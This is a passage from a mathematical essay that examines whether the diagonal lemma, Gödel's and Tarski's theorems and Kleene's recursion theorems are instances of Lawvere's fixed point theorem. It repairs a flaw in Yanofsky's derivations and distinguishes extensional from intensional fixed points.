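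T′ is still incomplete, by Rosser's improvement of Gödel's theorem. Rosser's formula R(x) expresses that the sentence with code x has a proof whose code is smaller than that of any proof of its negation. If T is consistent, it proves R(⌜S⌝) whenever it proves S, and ¬R(⌜S⌝) whenever it proves ¬S. Saitou and Noguchi combine these properties with the diagonal lemma, but they can also be used in Lawvere's argument. If T were also complete, it would prove either S and R(⌜S⌝) or ¬S and ¬R(⌜S⌝) for every sentence S, so R would be a truth predicate. With Rosser's formula, Lawvere's method therefore gives incompleteness from consistency alone, still without the diagonal lemma.

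### The 2006 reprint

Lawvere's 1969 paper ends with the incompleteness theorem. The 2006 reprint adds an appendix and a commentary, in which he described his method for demystifying Gödel's and Tarski's theorems as "some very simple algebra". He also wrote that many people found it hard to understand why Gödel's theorem was so often declared the most significant result of the twentieth century. According to him, scientists suspected that this publicity concealed an agenda for re-establishing belief as a substitute for science. He thought that attempts to use Gödel's work for this purpose had since become explicit, but he gave no examples.

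nLab quotes the complaint and agrees that the diagonal step is simple algebra, but it locates the technical core of Gödel's work in showing that arithmetic can encode provability. Lawvere's theorem takes this for granted in its hypotheses. His algebra therefore removes the mystery from the last step of the proof, and leaves the coding as hard as it was.

In the appendix, Lawvere wrote that he had realised shortly after publication that Γ was unnecessary for the first incompleteness theorem. Let B be a set of sentences that includes *true* and *false*. He now asks for a formula Sat such that, for every φ, there is a c for which Sat(c, a) and φ(a) are equivalent whenever both belong to B. If B contains every sentence, this is the definition of satisfaction, which no consistent theory can meet. If B contains only *true* and *false*, the condition is weaker and requires only that T never proves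 one of Sat(c, a) and φ(a) and refutes the other. When provability is representable, Pr(Sub(c, x)) meets this weaker condition. In a complete theory, *true* and *false* are the only sentences, so the weaker condition is the same as the definition of satisfaction. A consistent theory that meets the weaker condition is therefore incomplete.

For consistent theories of arithmetic, the weaker condition is equivalent to incompleteness. If T has an undecidable sentence U, we can let Sat(c, x) be U for every c and x. Sat(c, x) then never belongs to B, so the condition holds trivially. Proving Gödel's theorem requires finding a suitable Sat without already knowing an undecidable sentence, and the natural way to do that is still to code formulas and proofs.

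Lawvere ended the appendix by noting that the second incompleteness theorem may require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers. Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, similarly observes that the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on the choice of numbering and provability formula, and that there are few categorical studies of it. Rosser's formula R shows why the choice of formula matters. If T is consistent, R and the usual Pr are true of the same codes. But T proves ¬R(⌜0 = 1⌝), because it refutes 0 = 1, and it cannot prove ¬Pr(⌜0 = 1⌝). So one must specify how the formula expresses provability, as well as fix the relation between codes and sentences.

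Tarski's theorem can nevertheless be used to prove the second incompleteness theorem. Visser (2018), in *From Tarski to Gödel*, supposes that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, proves its own consistency. Inside any model of the theory (a structure in which its axioms hold), one can then define a second model, and inside that a third. Visser chooses the first model so that no further Σ₁ sentences could be added to those true in it without contradicting the axioms. The first two models then agree on all Σ₁ sentences. The Σ₁ sentences true in a model determine which sentences are true in the model constructed inside it, so the second and third models agree on every sentence. Truth in the third model is definable in the second, so the second model's own truth is also definable in it, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. As in Lawvere's proof of the first incompleteness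 theorem, the only diagonal argument is the one behind Tarski's theorem.

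## The diagonal lemma and whether it is an instance of the theorem

Gödel's undecidable sentence comes from the diagonal lemma. For every formula P(x), the lemma gives a sentence G that the theory T proves equivalent to P(⌜G⌝). G resembles a fixed point of the operation that turns a sentence S into P(⌜S⌝), and Yanofsky used this resemblance to derive the lemma from Lawvere's theorem. His derivation contains a mistake that is easy to repair, but the repair changes the theorem.

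### Yanofsky's derivation

In Yanofsky's table, the names are formulas with one free variable and the values are sentences. The entry for H and B is E(H, B) = H(⌜B⌝), which states that the code of B has property H. The map t sends a sentence S to P(⌜S⌝), so the diagonal function sends B to P(⌜B(⌜B⌝)⌝).

To find a row for this function, let D be the computable function that takes the code of B to the code of B(⌜B⌝). Let H₀(v) be the formula P(D(v)), which states that P holds of the code of the result of substituting v into the formula coded by v. For each B, the theory proves that D(⌜B⌝) = ⌜B(⌜B⌝)⌝, so it proves that H₀(⌜B⌝) is equivalent to P(⌜B(⌜B⌝)⌝). Row H₀ therefore matches the diagonal function. Let G be H₀(⌜H₀⌝), the entry in row H₀ and column H₀. Taking B to be H₀ in the equivalence gives G ↔ P(⌜G⌝).

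For example, let P(x) be "x is even", and suppose the codes are as follows.

| Expression | Code |
|---|---|
| v is prime | 17 |
| 17 is prime | 240 |
| H₀(v): D(v) is even | 52 |
| G: D(52) is even | 907 |

Putting 17 into formula 17 gives the sentence "17 is prime", so D(17) = 240, and H₀(17) is equivalent to "240 is even". Formula 52 is H₀, and putting 52 into it gives G, so D(52) = 907. T proves that D(52) = 907, so it also proves that G is equivalent to "907 is even". G is thus equivalent to the statement that its own code is even, which T refutes. G contains only the numeral 52 and a description of a calculation that gives 907, not the numeral 907 itself.

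### Equivalent formulas have different codes

Lawvere's theorem gives a y with t(y) = y, but G and P(⌜G⌝) are different sentences. Yanofsky therefore treated provably equivalent formulas as one, as Lawvere had done in his Lindenbaum category. But then E and t are not well defined. The formulas "v is prime" and "v is prime and v = v" are equivalent, so they count as the same name B. If their codes are 17 and 31, E(H, B) could be either H(17) or H(31).

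These need not be equivalent. In a counterexample from Higuchi, H(z) states that z is the code of one particular formula. If H(z) is "z = 17", for example, then T proves H(17) and refutes H(31). The same example, with sentences in place of formulas, shows that t isn't well defined either. Higuchi was warning against equivalence classes in general, but the example applies directly to Yanofsky's proof.

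Giving all equivalent sentences the same code would make t well defined, but the diagonal lemma would then be false. Let k be the code of the sentences that T refutes, and suppose no other sentence has that code. Let P(x) be "x = k". If T refutes S, it proves P(⌜S⌝). If T doesn't refute S, the code of S is not k, so T refutes P(⌜S⌝). If T is consistent, S and P(⌜S⌝) are not equivalent in either case, so t has no fixed point.

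### The repair

We can treat equivalent formulas as distinct and use equivalence only to compare values. Let A be the set of one-variable formulas and Y the set of sentences, so that E and t are ordinary functions. Write S ~ S′ if T proves that S and S′ are equivalent. Then E(H₀, B) ~ t(E(B, B)) for every B. Taking B = H₀ gives E(H₀, H₀) ~ t(E(H₀, H₀)), which is the diagonal lemma.

The same calculation works for any table E, any function t from Y to Y and any relation ~ on Y. If some name a satisfies E(a, x) ~ t(E(x, x)) for every x, then E(a, a) ~ t(E(a, a)).

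This differs from Lawvere's theorem because t need not send equivalent values to equivalent values. If ~ is an equivalence relation that t respects, then t defines a map on equivalence classes, and the class of E(a, a) is an ordinary fixed point of that map. If t doesn't respect ~, there is no such map for Lawvere's theorem to apply to.

Higuchi proves the lemma from codes in this way, without passing to classes. He doesn't claim that G and P(⌜G⌝) are the same string of symbols. If x occurs in P(x), they can't be the same string under the usual numberings, because G would have to contain a numeral for its own code, and that numeral would be longer than G.

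### Gödel's, Rosser's and Tarski's theorems

For Gödel's theorem, let P(x) be ¬Pr(x), where Pr is the usual provability formula. The lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬Pr(⌜G⌝).

1. If T proved G, it could verify the proof and so prove Pr(⌜G⌝). It would also prove ¬Pr(⌜G⌝), because this is equivalent to G. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
2. If T proved ¬G, it would prove Pr(⌜G⌝). If T is consistent, this is false, because G has no proof. So if T is also Σ₁-sound, it doesn't prove ¬G.

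The soundness assumption is necessary. As before, let T′ be a consistent theory T with the additional axiom "T is inconsistent". T′ proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that its Gödel sentence is provable, and therefore refutes that sentence.

Rosser's variant avoids the assumption by using a sentence equivalent to "for every proof of me, there is a proof of my negation with a smaller code". Yanofsky gives the formula but not the argument. Suppose T is consistent. If T proves the sentence, let k be the code of a proof. T proves that no number below k codes a proof of the negation. T therefore proves that the sentence has a proof, with code k, for which no proof of the negation has a smaller code, and this refutes the sentence. If T refutes the sentence, let k be the code of a proof of the negation. T proves that no number up to k codes a proof of the sentence, so it proves that any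 proof of the sentence has a code larger than k. This implies the sentence, so T proves it. Both cases contradict consistency.

Tarski's theorem follows quickly from the lemma. If T had a truth predicate True, the lemma would give a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). Since T would also prove True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, it would prove L ↔ ¬L.

Such a theory cannot express truth, but it can express which sentences are theorems, using Pr. Yanofsky therefore makes a slip when he concludes from this argument that the theory "cannot express its own theoremhood".

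The lemma also has uses that don't involve undecidable sentences. For example, Yanofsky describes Rohit Parikh's sentence Cₙ, which is equivalent to "Cₙ has no proof with fewer than n symbols". If Cₙ had such a proof, T could verify it and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, Cₙ is true, and T can prove it by checking every string of fewer than n symbols. For large n, any proof of Cₙ is very long, but there is a short proof that Cₙ is provable. If Cₙ had no proof, it would have none with fewer than n symbols, so it would be true and the search would prove it.

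### Löb's paradox

Yanofsky also used the lemma to "prove" every sentence A. He took P(x) to be "if the sentence with code x holds, then A", which gives a sentence C equivalent to C → A. If we assume C, then C → A holds, and so does A. This proves C → A, which is equivalent to C, so C holds and therefore A does too.

He thought this "looks like a real paradox" and suggested restricting the formulas to which the lemma applies. No restriction is needed, because his P(x) is not a formula of the theory. The variable x stands for a number, and a number can't be the first half of an "if … then" sentence. The theory would need a truth predicate to express that the sentence with code x holds, and Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate. The argument is another proof of Tarski's theorem, since a theory with a truth predicate would prove every A.

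Replacing truth with provability turns the paradox into Löb's theorem: if T proves Pr(⌜A⌝) → A, then T proves A. The lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to Pr(⌜C⌝) → A.

1. T can reason that if C is provable, then so is Pr(⌜C⌝) → A. If C is provable, Pr(⌜C⌝) is provable as well, and therefore so is A. T thus proves Pr(⌜C⌝) → Pr(⌜A⌝).
2. Together with the assumption Pr(⌜A⌝) → A, this gives Pr(⌜C⌝) → A, which is equivalent to C. So T proves C.
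3. Since T proves C, it also proves Pr(⌜C⌝), and therefore A.

If A is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove ¬Pr(⌜0 = 1⌝), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Ikeda observes that the proof of Löb's theorem constructs a fixed point twice, once to obtain C and again to derive A from C.

### Kleene's two recursion theorems

The same issue arises with programs, where Kleene proved two fixed point theorems. Suppose an operation F turns each computable partial function g into a computable partial function F(g). F is effective if a program can compute the values of F(g) from any program for g. Kleene's first recursion theorem is that every effective operation on functions has a fixed point, a computable partial function g with F(g) = g. For example, let F(g) be the function with value 1 at 0 and n·g(n−1) at each n > 0. The fixed point of F is the factorial function.

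The second recursion theorem gives, for every computable partial function f(e, x), a program e that computes f(e, x) on each input x, so a program can use its own code as data. For example, if f(e, x) = e, the program outputs its own code. Kavvos (2017), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*, compares the first and second recursion theorems in the lambda calculus, a simple programming language in which functions apply to terms. For every term f, the first theorem gives a term u with u = fu, and the second gives a term u with u = f⌜u⌝, where ⌜u⌝ is the code of u.

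An equivalent form of the second theorem states that for every total computable function h there is a number n such that programs n and h(n) compute the same function. Terwijn (2024) explains in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* that n is a fixed point at the level of codes and need not satisfy h(n) = n. Higuchi's example is h(n) = n + 1. No number equals its successor, but the theorem gives two consecutive programs that compute the same function.

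Yanofsky's proof of this form has the same flaw as his proof of the diagonal lemma. He defines a map that sends the function computed by program n to the function computed by program h(n). One of his applications is a program that outputs its own number, for which h(n) is a program that outputs n on every input. If programs 5 and 8 compute the same function, the map would have to send that function to both the constant function 5 and the constant function 8, so it would not be well defined.

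The same repair works here. Let names and values be program numbers, let t be h, and write m ~ n if programs m and n compute the same function. Let E(a, x) be the program that, on input z, first runs program a on x and then, if this outputs a number v, runs program v on z. The function that takes x to h(E(x, x)) is computable, so some program a computes it. Then E(a, x) ~ h(E(x, x)) for every x. Taking x = a shows that n = E(a, a) satisfies n ~ h(n).

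Yanofsky's map is well defined in his other main application, Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide a nontrivial property of the functions that programs compute. Suppose a program could decide such a property, and let a be a program whose function has the property and b a program whose function lacks it. We could then compute the map h that sends every program whose function has the property to b, and every other program to a. The programs n and h(n) would never compute the same function, which contradicts the recursion theorem. Since h sends all programs for the same function to the same program, it also defines a map on functions.

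### Extensional and intensional fixed points

Kavvos (2016), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality*, argues that Lawvere's theorem corresponds to Kleene's first recursion theorem and not to the second. He calls a fixed point extensional if the operation depends only on what a sentence or program means, and intensional if the operation applies to its code. A map in a category must give equal results for equal inputs, so Lawvere's theorem yields extensional fixed points. The diagonal lemma and the second recursion theorem yield intensional ones. (Higuchi calls Kleene's fixed point "extensional", but he means that programs n and h(n) compute the same function, not that h ignores how programs are written.)

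Kavvos's proof of the first theorem never uses the assumption that the operation treats programs for the same function alike, so it also proves the second theorem. Lawvere's theorem has the same proof, but its statement leaves out the additional cases. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), Kavvos called Lawvere's notion of fixed point "far too coarse" for most applications in logic and computer science.

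Kavvos proved a version of Lawvere's theorem that includes the missing cases. For each object Y, he adds an object QY of codes for its values, and t becomes a map from QY to Y. The names in the table are codes, and a quoting map turns each code into a code for that code. From a name x, one can compute the code of the entry E(x, x) and apply t to it. If every map from names to Y agrees with some row at all points, then for every t there is a value y equal to t applied to the code of y. This requires a generalised kind of category, in which equal maps can have different codes. If every value is its own code, the result reduces to Lawvere's theorem.

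The two kinds of fixed point are also related through codes. Suppose an evaluator maps each code back to its value. Given any t from Y to Y, we can evaluate a code and then apply t. An intensional fixed point of this combined operation is an extensional fixed point of t. Programs have an evaluator, the universal program, which is why the second recursion theorem implies the first. For sentences, an evaluator would be a truth predicate. It would give negation a fixed point, so a consistent theory cannot have a truth predicate.

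Kavvos left a categorical proof of the diagonal lemma out of the 2016 paper because he found his attempts inelegant. Ikeda supplied one. His framework has codes for formulas and for the terms one can substitute into them, and maps that carry out substitution on codes. He uses these to construct the function D and prove that for every P there is a sentence equivalent to P applied to that sentence's code. The diagonal lemma and a lambda calculus version of the second recursion theorem are special cases of this result, but Lawvere's theorem in general is not. In a cartesian closed category, Ikeda's theorem starts from a map from Yᴬ to A, which turns functions into names, whereas Lawvere's starts from a map from A to Yᴬ. Neither theorem seems to imply the other.

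Ikeda concludes that Lawvere's theorem is effective for negative results, such as Tarski's, but doesn't seem to produce intensional fixed points. The example with shared codes supports this conclusion. On classes of equivalent sentences, the map that Yanofsky needs is either undefined or, for some P, has no fixed point. The theorem has positive applications, including the first recursion theorem, but their fixed points are extensional.

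### Maps with several values

Others claim a closer connection. Roberts lists Gödel's first incompleteness theorem among the special cases that Yanofsky derived from Lawvere's results. That is a fair description of the incompleteness theorem, since Lawvere's own derivation of it needs no intensional fixed point. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) goes further and calls the diagonal lemma itself an instance of Lawvere's theorem for sets. This can't be literally true, because Lawvere's theorem requires every function to have a row, which is impossible if there are two different values.

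A modest generalisation comes closer to justifying the claim. Bauer (2023), in *Spreen spaces and the synthetic Kreisel-Lacombe-Shoenfield-Tseitin theorem*, works in synthetic computability, where one reasons directly about mathematical objects and cannot refer to their codes. To replace arguments that depend on codes, he uses multivalued maps, which can have several values at one input. His recursion theorem provides fixed points for such maps, where a fixed point of a map t is a y that is one of the values of t at y.

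Yanofsky's t becomes well defined on classes if we allow it several values. Let its values at the class of S be the classes of P(⌜S′⌝) for all sentences S′ equivalent to S. A class is then a fixed point exactly when it contains a sentence S′ such that T proves S′ ↔ P(⌜S′⌝), which is the kind of sentence the diagonal lemma provides.

Lawvere's calculation also carries over, provided the names remain individual formulas and only the values are classes. For each B, the entry E(H₀, B) is one of the values of t at E(B, B). Taking B = H₀ shows that E(H₀, H₀) is one of the values of t at itself. The diagonal lemma is therefore an instance of a multivalued version of Lawvere's theorem, which has essentially the same proof, but not of the theorem Lawvere stated, where t has a single value at each point.
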